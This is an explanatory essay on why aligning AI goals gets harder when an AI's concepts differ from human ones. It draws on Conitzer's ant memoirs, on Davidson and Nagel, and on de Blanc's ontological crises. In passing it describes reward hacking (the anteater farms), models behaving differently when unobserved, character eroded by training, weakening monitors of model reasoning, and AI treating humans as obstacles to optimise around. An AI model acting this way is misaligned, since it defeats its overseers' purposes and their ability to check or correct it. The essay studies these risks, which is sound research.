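# Why aligning an AI's goals gets harder when humans cannot follow how it thinks

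## The problem and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want or value, including in situations the systems did not meet in training. The word covers several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one school that cares above all about preventing a takeover by future AI, and that calls a system misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use a broader definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, in which alignment is the problem of building machines that faithfully try to do what people want, or what people ought to want.

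One claim about alignment is that it gets harder as an AI's thinking becomes harder for humans to follow. Any capable system learns some way of dividing up the world, including what things there are, what properties they have and what causes what. Researchers call this its world model, or ontology. When it roughly matches the human one, people can tell the system what they want, check its work and guess what it will do next. These tasks all get harder as the match gets worse.

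*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have an accurate model of its environment encoded in its behaviour. This is a reason to expect capable systems to have world models, but it doesn't show that those models use human concepts. The proof covers only environments that the agent observes completely, where the question of which concepts the agent would pick out for itself hardly comes up.

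### Stating, checking and predicting

It is hard to state a goal to a helper that does not share your concepts. Suppose someone asks a neighbour to weed the garden. A weed is any plant the owner does not want in that spot, so no botanist could define the word from the plants alone. The neighbour has the same concept and gets it more or less right. A helper that sorted plants only by the chemistry of their sap would need a list of species, and that list would fail if it included poppies and the owner had grown fond of a stray one.

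Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think people and language models are already in this position. They describe human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and suspect that even the overlap is partly an illusion, because what a model treats as "sentiment" or "high-quality code" probably differs from what a person means by it. They propose new words as a remedy. In a small demonstration, they trained a model to attach one new word to a human notion of response length and another to a human notion of variety, and the model's answers changed as intended. They also coined a word for the model's own notion of a good answer, to help people find out what that notion was. They assume the difference in concepts rather than show it, and length is about the easiest concept they could have chosen, since anyone can count words.

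Somebody then has to check the result. A parent checking maths homework done by an unfamiliar method can see that the answers match the back of the book, but may not be able to tell whether the working is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect a similar problem when AI agents do alignment research and humans review it. Some errors will be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so alert the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who notices this can fix it in seconds, but few would think to look. Errors would be harder to catch if the agents' arguments relied on concepts foreign to humans, because a reviewer could then look directly at an error without recognising it. Bowkis and colleagues say this may happen with far more capable systems. They also give reasons for worry unrelated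 to concepts, such as the volume of work the agents could produce.

Proposals for human oversight tend not to address whether humans can follow how an AI thinks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that they all assume "a rough parity of cognitive architecture" between those who govern and those they govern.

Predicting behaviour can go wrong even when checking it has gone well. A dog that has kept off the sofa for a year may have learned to stay off it always, or only while somebody is watching. The year's behaviour fits both, so the owner can't tell which until the dog is left alone.

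Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) turn this into a theorem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome depends partly on the patient's blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly what each treatment does among the patients it trained on. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the illness that produce identical statistics for the original patients but different success rates for the new ones. In the first model, treatment B succeeds in four cases out of five and treatment A in one. In the second, A succeeds in four out of five and B in two. An observer who has watched the AI treat all the original patients cannot tell which model it has learned, or therefore which treatment it will pick for the new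 ones.

Despite this result, an observer can sometimes prove that the AI will not take a particular action, provided the new condition was common enough in training. That guarantee is useful when the action is dangerous. In the medical example, however, the observer cannot rule out any choice. Prediction fails there even though the observer and the AI describe the world with the same variables, and blood pressure, drugs and recovery are all ordinary human concepts. Much of the difficulty therefore arises even without unfamiliar concepts. An observer who lacked the AI's concepts would presumably do worse still, because they could not even list the candidate models.

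### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

A capability gap is a difference in how well two minds perform the same tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person can, but a patient person with a pencil can redo the whole calculation. A conceptual gap is a difference in the concepts two minds use, so that one cannot restate the other's thoughts in its own terms. An AI system could in principle reason with categories that no human language has a word for, and extra time would not help a person follow that reasoning.

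The standard illustration is an air conditioner. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes asking a person from the 10th century how someone in the 20th might cool a house. The person could offer sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. But the same person, however intelligent, would have no reason to expect an air conditioner to work even after seeing its exact blueprint, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

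Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that an AI could also be less competent than a human overall and still surprise people, because it searches among options that humans handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things are cases of this.

People dispute how wide a conceptual gap can get, and the answer seems to depend on the domain. At noughts and crosses, no mind, however clever, could find a strategy that people don't already know. People understand chemistry well enough to be confident that no superior mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. They understand human psychology less well, and keep discovering new ways to exploit it. Those who expect wide gaps also argue from history. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the 20th, and it is not obvious why the present generation should be the first to know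 the world's real laws. But someone from the 10th century could have *learned* how an air conditioner works. Hewitt and colleagues cite a similar case from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. A concept that people lack but can learn is a much smaller obstacle than one that no explanation could teach them, as no explanation could teach a chimpanzee how an air conditioner works. The LessWrong entry leaves open whether machines will ever have concepts that humans cannot learn.

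The distinction matters because the claim is about concepts, but much of the evidence people cite measures capability. Experiments in which a weak model trains a stronger one, for instance, score both on the same tasks. Some arguments also treat a gap in capability as a gap in concepts. Hewitt and colleagues give two replies to the view that larger models will come to share human concepts on their own. The first is that superhuman machines will probably widen the communication gap, since by definition people do not yet know how to do what they cannot do, but the calculator is a counterexample. The second, better reply is that a meaningless change to one word of a prompt can drastically alter a model's response, and people have not yet found a way to reason about why. Public argument blurs the distinction further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk, finds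 twelve speakers who argue from misaligned goals and four who argue from the gap in intelligence. Neither argument, as the study summarises it, requires the AI to think in unfamiliar concepts.

### Why nobody chooses a network's concepts

The question would barely arise in ordinary software, because programmers write the concepts in. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers leave a tip because a human specifically programmed it to. Generative AI isn't programmed this way. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". He says it is, to a first approximation, the product of repeating one simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power.

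A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output falls short of the target, adjusts each number slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats the process. Engineers choose the data, the measure of success and the overall layout of the network, but they do not choose the internal categories that form because they help reduce the shortfall. Pachocki compares studying the result to neuroscience, in that researchers can find some small mechanisms but have no description of the whole network's behavior that they can fully understand. Because Pachocki and Amodei each lead an AI company or its research, one might discount their claims about what their products can do. Their admission that they do not fully understand those products is harder to attribute to salesmanship.

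A model's concepts may still be familiar to humans, though nothing guarantees it. A language model at first learns mostly by imitating human writing, which should pull its concepts towards human ones. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this imitation is why today's models are so easy to coax into helpful and honest behaviour, and that the advantage will fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. If that is right, reassuring results from today's models may be weak evidence about later ones.

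Pachocki is concerned with how alignment generalises, and he divides it into two kinds. *Goal alignment* means that the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes following the right person's instructions and working out what people want. *Value alignment* is the ability to hold high-level principles and generalise from them, so that the AI acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or when someone puts it in an unfamiliar or hostile situation. If a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list, goal alignment gets the AI to work on the list, and value alignment keeps it from doing so by frightening patients into withdrawing. An AI that frightened patients away could also be said to have misunderstood the goal, and Pachocki grants that the boundary is blurry, because caring about a goal properly includes caring about the intentions behind it. When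 he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

Pachocki sees the fundamental challenge as generalisation, meaning how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. As machines get smarter, they work on higher-level concepts in settings less and less like those they trained in, and they may not keep the values their developers taught them. He finds a weakness in each of the two main kinds of alignment method. Developers can reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as judge, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. They can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters it absorbed from human writing, but intensive training on difficult objectives can then erode the good character, as the model learns to bend its respectable-sounding reasoning towards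 whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists and that people are unlikely to find one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore puts much of his hope in monitoring what models do and how they reason, though he reports that monitoring their reasoning is becoming less reliable.

The essay only partly supports the claim about concepts. "Higher-level" concepts can still be human ones. A physics student works with higher-level concepts than a schoolchild does, and the two can still talk. Most of the problems Pachocki describes would also arise in a system that shared every human concept but met situations its training had not covered.

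An AI might describe the world exactly as people do and still have strange motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the fear that AIs will be "too alien to be safe" because training will leave them with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards there but lead to catastrophe on unfamiliar inputs.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

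People can foresee some things about a mind more capable than their own. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s, could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers built it to play better than they could, so they could not foresee its every move. They still knew that it would try to win and that it would beat most opponents. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a human of superhuman intelligence. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

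Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to explain how a spectator can be unsure of Deep Blue's next move and still expect it to win. The spectator puts odds on Deep Blue's possible next moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those odds. The spectator then has the same expectations about either player's next move, but quite different expectations about who will win. If Deep Blue plays a move the spectator thought unlikely, the sensible conclusion is that it found something good and its opponent should worry, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Besides the odds on each move, the spectator knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to winning.

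The reassurance depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it in. Nobody writes the goal into a trained network, so people have to infer it from behaviour, which caused the trouble in the examples of the medical AI and the dog on the sofa. Arbital notes that some inference is possible without knowing the goal. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

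Chess is also an easy case for the observer, because it involves a capability gap but hardly any conceptual gap. Checkmate is a human concept, and a beginner can recognise it on the board. If an AI were aiming for an outcome that people could not describe, they might be quite certain that it would succeed without knowing what it would bring about.

People often conflate two fears about such a system. One is that people would be irrelevant to it, so their welfare would not enter its calculations and any harm to them would be a side effect. The other is that people would be in its way, because they hold resources it could use or a switch that turns it off. Within a page, Grey and Segerie move from describing humans as "another constraint to optimize around" to describing a system that is simply indifferent to them. A conceptual gap affects the two cases differently, because a system can overlook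 people without understanding them, but to work around them it has to predict what they will do, which requires a fairly good model of people.

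## A thought experiment: ants giving instructions to humans

An AI far more capable than people might have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts can barely describe. Nobody can give an example, because doing so would require having thought of it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025) avoids this problem by putting ants in the place of humans and humans in the place of the AI. He imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with ant interests, and asks what success would have looked like. Human readers can judge the result because they know roughly what ants need and what humans can do that no ant could conceive of.

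Conitzer assumes that alignment is technically possible, and the humans in his scenarios reliably do what they are aligned to do. He sets aside whether the arrangement would be fair to the humans and asks only whether the ants should be satisfied with it.

He sets two more ground rules. The first is that "aligned" means the humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. An entomologist who kindly looked after ants according to human ideas of ant welfare would not count, because the ants would have no control over what happened to them. The second is that nobody upgrades the ants' brains, though the ants can learn things and communicate with the humans as far as communication is possible. Applied to people and AI, this rules out merging with the machine or re-engineering the human brain.

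### Seven memoirs

Conitzer tells the story as a series of memoirs, each by a human who serves the ants under a different kind of alignment. The first human is building a bridge for his colony when he hears a cry and helps kill an anteater. He and his companions have a fixed set of tasks that the ants understand, and the humans do them far better than ants could. Then ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease because it was not one of their tasks, so they don't know what to do or even whether the deaths call for a response. They keep working, not especially troubled, while the colonies collapse.

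In the second memoir, the ants give the humans a reward instead of a list of tasks. Killing an anteater near a colony brings the humans deep satisfaction, which they may pursue however they like. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release each animal right beside a colony to enjoy spearing it. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which saddens the humans, but on average this approach maximises their satisfaction. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A careful person could have foreseen the usual cautionary example, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. But the ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards, because they cannot grasp what a farm is. Conitzer thinks people might likewise never find out what had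 gone wrong.

One way to prevent such surprises is to train the helper on demonstrations, so that it does only the kinds of things it has seen done. Another is to forbid it to act on any theory its masters can't understand. The humans in the third memoir work under a restriction of this kind, though they may study what they like in their spare time. When a fungus strikes the ants, the humans identify it quickly but carry on as before, because fighting a fungus isn't one of the things they do for ants. Colonies die, and the humans, with fewer left to serve, have more free time and learn a great deal.

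The fourth group of humans may only give the ants information. Conitzer compares this to "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that answers questions and does not act in the world. After much effort, the humans manage to tell the ants where food and predators are. This doesn't always help, because an ant can know where an anteater is and still fail to escape. The humans cannot explain infectious disease to the ants, so the fungus defeats the ants again.

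The fifth group may act on any theory they like, provided the ants could recognise the action itself. Moving an ant qualifies, so the humans steer infected ants away from the colony and keep healthy ones from following. This slows the fungus. An antifungal drug would stop it, but nothing in an ant's experience resembles making or using one, so the humans may not use the drug and many colonies die. The restriction might not even prevent abuse. Conitzer points out that humans with the wrong reward could steer ants *towards* anteaters, then step in at the last moment and enjoy the kill.

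In the sixth memoir, the ants protect a few things and leave the rest to the humans. Nobody may alter the ant hill or move the ants off the Earth. The humans guard against new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes, and they are working on a way to steer the Earth to safety as the sun changes. Laboratories cover Mars, and the humans plan to keep expanding through the galaxy, all for the safety of the ants. The ants arguably do better here than in any of the other stories, but Conitzer still has doubts about putting a whole universe to work for one species on one planet. The ants might also have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but under these protections nobody may offer them the chance. The approach also assumes that the protected concepts refer to something real, which they may not, as when people care about what happens to ghosts.

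The last narrator is a lowly engineer of ant spaceships. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council gave up asking the ants about such things long ago. It now infers their preferences from their behaviour and the little they can communicate, and its members disagree about how to interpret either. Conitzer connects this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's approach, in which an AI starts out uncertain what people want and learns it from what they do. But there may be no fact about what an ant would want from relativity. An ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature, and the Council might learn little about ordinary ants from that ant's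 wishes. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then, like the entomologist, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

### What the restrictions cost

In four of the seven stories, a disease destroys colonies that human science could have saved. The ants in these stories keep control by limiting the humans to work that ants can assign, copy, understand or recognise, which rules out an antifungal. A restriction that the ants can understand excludes most of the help along with the danger. In the other three stories, the humans may use everything they know, and the ants have no real say in what happens to the colony.

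Roman Yampolskiy argues for a harsher version of this trade-off in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also contains Conitzer's chapter. The editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, summarise his view as being that an AI that people can safely control cannot exceed human capabilities. The ant stories don't support a claim that strong. The humans who could take only actions the ants recognised still quarantined infected ants, on the basis of a theory that no ant had. The ants therefore controlled humans who were more capable than they were. How much the ants lose depends on how much of the useful help takes a form they could recognise, and nobody knows that proportion for people and a future AI.

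The analogy also leaves out that people often authorise things they do not understand. A patient can agree to take an antifungal without knowing how it kills the fungus, because she knows what it is to be ill and to get better. Unlike ants, which presumably have no concept of medicine or consent, people could tell an AI in human terms what result they wanted and leave the method open.

It wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the anteater farms also began with a goal that made sense to ants. The patient trusts the drug partly because other people understand it, and partly because researchers tested it on volunteers and looked for side effects. If no human understood the drug, the tests could still show whether patients recovered, but they would be less useful for finding harms that nobody had thought to look for or could have described.

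The seven stories do not prove that every kind of alignment would fail. Conitzer says that he may have missed something important, and that he would be very interested if a reader thought of a kind that avoids all these problems.

### The machines researchers may have in mind

It is odd that talented researchers keep working on these approaches if so many of them would not work for the ants. Conitzer suspects that many of these researchers have in mind a weaker AI, one less far beyond humans than humans are beyond ants, and he does not think they are simply misguided.

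They may, for example, expect AI to go only a little beyond human intelligence. Such a system might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With effort and help, people could still contribute to its decisions. Conitzer doubts that intelligence stops so close to the human level, given how recently humans appeared. He also sees a hint that people are already near their limits in how little intuitive understanding they have of quantum physics a century after its development. This hint is weak, because physicists can calculate with quantum theory, test it and build devices that depend on it, while no ant can do anything comparable with the theory of infection.

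He finds it more realistic that an AI could be vastly superior to humans in some respects and inferior in others. It might design and release an organism that killed everyone, yet be unable to produce a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Or it might understand very little but imitate people well enough to be effective and dangerous, while still making odd mistakes that revealed its lack of understanding. Both are capability gaps, because the danger comes from the AI's speed, scale or skill. A person might follow everything the system did and still be too slow to stop it.

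Another possibility is an AI that is not superintelligent but could build something that is. People would want it to refuse, or to help them align its successor. Conitzer expects some benefit from such help, but thinks the AI would probably know as little as its makers about how things look to a superintelligent mind.

Finally, an AI might far surpass people intellectually and still not know what it is like to be one. Conitzer compares such an AI to the scientist in a well-known philosophical example who has learned everything about colour while confined to a black-and-white environment, but does not know what it is like to see red. The conceptual gap is reversed in this case, because the AI is the one that lacks something. Alignment researchers would then have to find a way to convey the missing knowledge to it, perhaps all at once at the start.

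Conitzer thinks all these cases are worth working on, and wants researchers to be clear about which one they are addressing. He grants that people might settle for one of the imperfect arrangements in the memoirs, as long as they acknowledged its limits. He also observes that the approaches researchers can test today are the least likely to carry over to superintelligence.

### Moral facts as a way out

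Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them. Conitzer suggests that people who accept it can feel more comfortable leaving matters to a superintelligent AI, because it would be more likely than they are to discover the facts about right and wrong. It might then act on what it found, either by natural inclination or because its makers had pushed it far enough in that direction for it to work out the rest. If there are no moral facts, people would still have to rely on instructions that may go wrong.

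The argument has a gap, because an AI that knew exactly what was right might have no interest in doing it, much as a burglar can know that burglary is wrong and still steal. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into a normative part, which concerns the values an AI should have, and a technical part. Moral realism could at best solve the normative part.

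The answer might also be unwelcome. Conitzer asks what people would do if the right course turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who would refuse wants the AI to serve human interests, and an AI that follows moral truth might not do that. Leaving the decision to the AI also means giving up the significant degree of human control that Conitzer's definition of alignment was meant to preserve.

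Because so much seems to depend on questions like this one, he suggests that aligning a superintelligent AI may be "philosophy-complete". In computer science, a problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and solving it would provide a solution to every other problem in the class, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. If alignment is philosophy-complete, nobody could do it really well without being able to resolve every philosophical problem, or at least every one that makes sense.

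In computer science, researchers prove that a problem is complete for a class by showing how to turn every other problem in the class into it. Conitzer doesn't attempt anything like that for philosophy. He connects alignment to moral realism and to whether outsiders can know what an experience is like, and says that other problems are not hard to tie in. This makes it plausible that alignment depends on some hard philosophy, but it is much less clear that a well-aligned AI would require a settled view on, say, whether numbers exist.

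Completeness would not make the problem hopeless either. When computer scientists find that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for a method that solves every case exactly and quickly, and look instead for methods that do reasonably well in reasonable time. Conitzer hopes something similar is possible for alignment, perhaps with help from advanced AI that is not yet superhuman, or through a long period of reflection if people can avoid a race.

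### Whether some ideas lie beyond people for good

The memoirs depend on the strong assumption that the ants could never understand fungi and farms, however long anyone spent explaining them. The analogy applies fully to humans only if some ideas are beyond them in the same way.

In the interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, the host summarises the physicist David Deutsch's view that nothing in the universe is beyond human understanding, and that a superintelligent AI would not differ in kind from people. Deutsch calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. Computers are similar in that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, so an old laptop and a supercomputer differ only in speed and storage. If minds are like this, an AI might think a million times faster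 than a person, but it could not have a thought that people were in principle unable to understand. Comparing humans to ants would then be wrong, because ants can't explain anything.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about time and memory. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer told Deutsch that nobody can easily expand the memory and speed of a human brain. He also asked whether everyone could explain what the cleverest people can, given that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at a level where people cannot total a bank deposit slip. Those figures describe what people can do now, not what they could learn. The point about memory is harder to answer, particularly under Conitzer's rule against altering the brain. Paper and computers can hold what a brain cannot, but a person who checks a proof one line at a time may confirm every step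 without grasping why the result is true. A child can likewise follow the rules for long division without knowing what division is. The comparison with computers covers only carrying out a procedure, not understanding it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson raises a different objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argues that people could never have good grounds for calling another mind's concepts radically different from their own. Davidson treats a conceptual scheme as whatever a group of mutually translatable languages can express, so two minds would have different schemes only if their languages could not be fully translated into each other. He first considers total failure of translation, in which a wholly alien scheme would be largely true but impossible for anyone to translate. Davidson argues that we cannot understand what it means for sentences to be true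 in a language without translating them into one we know. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if and only if snow is white, which already translates it.

Davidson also considers reaching the alien language through an intermediary. Suppose people could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how people would know that the Saturnians were translating. If the Saturnians seemed to say so, people should wonder whether their own translation of Saturnian was correct. The same doubt would arise if people relied on one AI to explain the thoughts of a stronger one.

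Partial failure is easier to make sense of, but it gives less support to the idea of alien minds. Davidson imagines a companion who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The companion may have misjudged the mast or may use the word differently. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word differently. A listener can interpret him only by assuming that he is right about most things. The listener can recognize disagreements only against that shared background, and nothing forces the listener to treat one as a difference in concepts rather than in belief. Davidson concludes that no one could ever judge that others had radically different concepts. He does not conclude that everybody shares one scheme, because he thinks that claim makes no more sense.

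Davidson's argument usefully counters talk of AI as a wholly alien mind. A model that answers questions in English about cooking and tax law must share a great deal with its users, or they couldn't tell that it was answering. But Davidson says in passing that he will neglect cases where translation works in only one direction, and the ants are such a case, because humans can describe an ant's foraging in English but no ant can describe a laboratory. His argument also concerns what people could have grounds to say about another mind, so it leaves open whether that mind has thoughts they would never recognise.

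Thomas Nagel thinks it would be absurd to infer that such thoughts don't exist. His paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) uses much the same device as Conitzer, with Martians trying to understand humans. Bats find their way by sonar, which is unlike any human sense, and people can form only a schematic idea of what that is like. Intelligent Martians might be equally unable to imagine human experience, but if they concluded that being human was not like anything definite, people would know they were wrong. Nagel infers that there may be facts that humans could never grasp, "even if the species lasted forever", because of how their minds are built. He distinguishes these from facts that people could understand but happen never to discover. Had the Black Death killed everyone, nobody would have discovered Georg Cantor's transfinite numbers, but humans were still capable of understanding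 them.

Nagel's bat example is limited to facts about experience, which someone can fully grasp only from a particular point of view. Nagel says that a Martian with no sense of sight could understand lightning as a physical event, though it would never acquire the human concept of lightning, which is tied to how lightning looks. Many kinds of minds could likewise study a drug or a weapon designed by an AI. The example therefore gives little reason to think that an AI's plans would be forever closed to people. It gives more reason to worry that an AI might know all the physical facts about a human life and still miss part of what matters in it. Nagel allows that even experience can be understood to a degree from outside. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane and listening, and someone who knew what that was like might get a rough idea of what it is like to be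 a bat.

Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. A monkey cannot grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be the one species without such limits. He suggests that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain accounts for consciousness. That property would be natural, and another kind of mind might easily understand it.

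Jerry Fodor, reviewing McGinn in the London Review of Books, described the idea as people being either not smart enough or "smart in the wrong way", and added that these might be the same thing. For alignment they would be rather different, since the first is a gap in capability and the second a gap in concepts.

The case for cognitive closure is weak. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, reports that McGinn himself calls the thesis an intuition rather than an argument, and objects that it fits badly with intellectual history, in which many questions that once looked permanently out of reach were later answered. But that record can't establish Deutsch's view either, because it contains only ideas that people have had. If some idea were closed to every human, no human could point to it as a counterexample. Conitzer says he is not sure how anyone could be confident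 that nothing significant lies beyond what people can learn.

### If the gap is partial, or slow to close

Much of the problem would remain even if Deutsch were right. Suppose the ants could learn about infection, but it took them ten years, and the fungus killed a colony in one summer. Humans who could only give information would still be explaining when the colony died. Humans who could take only actions the ants recognised would still be unable to use the antifungal. Any such restriction would harm the ants if they needed help before they could understand it.

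The number of decisions can have the same effect. If an AI made a thousand decisions a day and an expert needed a day to follow each one, it would take a thousand experts to keep up, even though any of them could understand any single decision. The volume alone could leave people approving decisions they had not understood.

But some of the memoirs would improve a good deal. Ants that eventually understood farming could change the reward that had led to the farms, if enough of them were still alive. They could decide for themselves whether a slightly altered hill on another planet still counted as a hill. The Council could teach relativity to a few ants and ask them about the spaceships. Learning would change what those ants wanted, but education does that to people too, and few people would dismiss a trained doctor's opinion of a treatment as a guide to what her patients would want.

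People would also have more options if the gap closed slowly than if it were permanent. They could ask an AI to wait while they caught up, at least where waiting was safe, or train specialists in advance to follow its work in one field. Waiting would mean losing some benefits, and a developer that refused to wait would gain an advantage over one that agreed. This is presumably why Conitzer links his hope for a long reflection to avoiding a race.

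If people could learn some of an AI's ideas but not others, they would need to know which were which. Davidson's local failures of translation are easy to spot when a sentence comes out as nonsense, but a simplified explanation can make sense and still leave something out. The humans in the memoirs could tell the ants where a predator was, so perhaps they could also have marked the fungus's location as dangerous. That message would have been true and would have saved some ants, but it would have given them no reason to suspect that there was more to know.

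## Formal models: carrying a goal from one description of the world to another

An AI may start with one description of the world and a goal stated in its terms, then learn a better description that lacks some of those terms. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, because the AI cannot plan until it has decided what its goal now means. The Council in Conitzer's last memoir faced a similar problem when it had to decide what ants would want from relativity, a concept no ant has.

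De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's goal is in effect about atoms. Suppose the agent then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are not fundamental in quantum mechanics, and the agent's new description of the world may not include them at all. The agent still has its old goal but can no longer tell which states of the world would satisfy it.

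A programmer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the agent keeps the same sensors whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build an agent to change something in the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that change. An agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

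### De Blanc's map between two models

De Blanc works with small models that have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading with some probability. The old and new models share actions and readings, but their states may differ. The agent's goal is a utility function, which scores how desirable each state of the old model is.

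To carry the goal over, he looks for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

Here U₀ is the old utility function, U₁ is the new one, and φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t.

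The choice of φ depends only on how the states behave, not on their names. De Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, and he wants the pair to let either model stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also match. De Blanc measures every discrepancy with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and picks the two maps that minimize the total.

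De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. In the best result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, the second and fourth squares correspond to the old second and third, and the middle square corresponds about equally to each of those two old squares. This makes the right end worth 1 and every other square 0, so the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

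The goal in this example is easy to carry over because the agent can see when it has arrived. If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square, the same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the symmetry of the corridor, but if the owner wanted the agent on the second square to guard a door, the middle square might be worth nothing.

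De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models, and requires an unmanageable amount of computation when the models are large. It doesn't cover agents that gain new sensors or new ways of acting. It also relies on the two models being similar in structure, which he thinks is reasonable because both describe the same reality. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since an agent meant to serve human values may need to do the same.

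### Diamonds and ghosts

A made-up example shows the trouble with that half point. Suppose an agent that values diamonds at 1 each learns a new physics. The new physics includes doped lattices, diamond-like crystals with other atoms mixed in, which the agent's old model never described. With the materials it has, the agent can make either 10 ordinary diamonds or 15 doped ones. If a doped one counts as 0.6 of a diamond, the 15 are worth 9, so the agent makes the ordinary ones. If it counts as 0.8, they are worth 12, so the agent makes the doped ones. The choice changes at two thirds, and the old goal doesn't determine whether the value should be above or below that.

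A method like de Blanc's could supply a number by comparing how the doped lattice behaves with how the old model predicted diamonds would behave. Whether that number was any good would depend on what the diamonds were for, since hardness matters for drill bits and colour matters for rings. The agent could ask people, which solves the problem as long as they can learn what a doped lattice is. If they could not, the agent would have to choose the number itself, or ask about a simplified version of the choice that might leave out what mattered to them.

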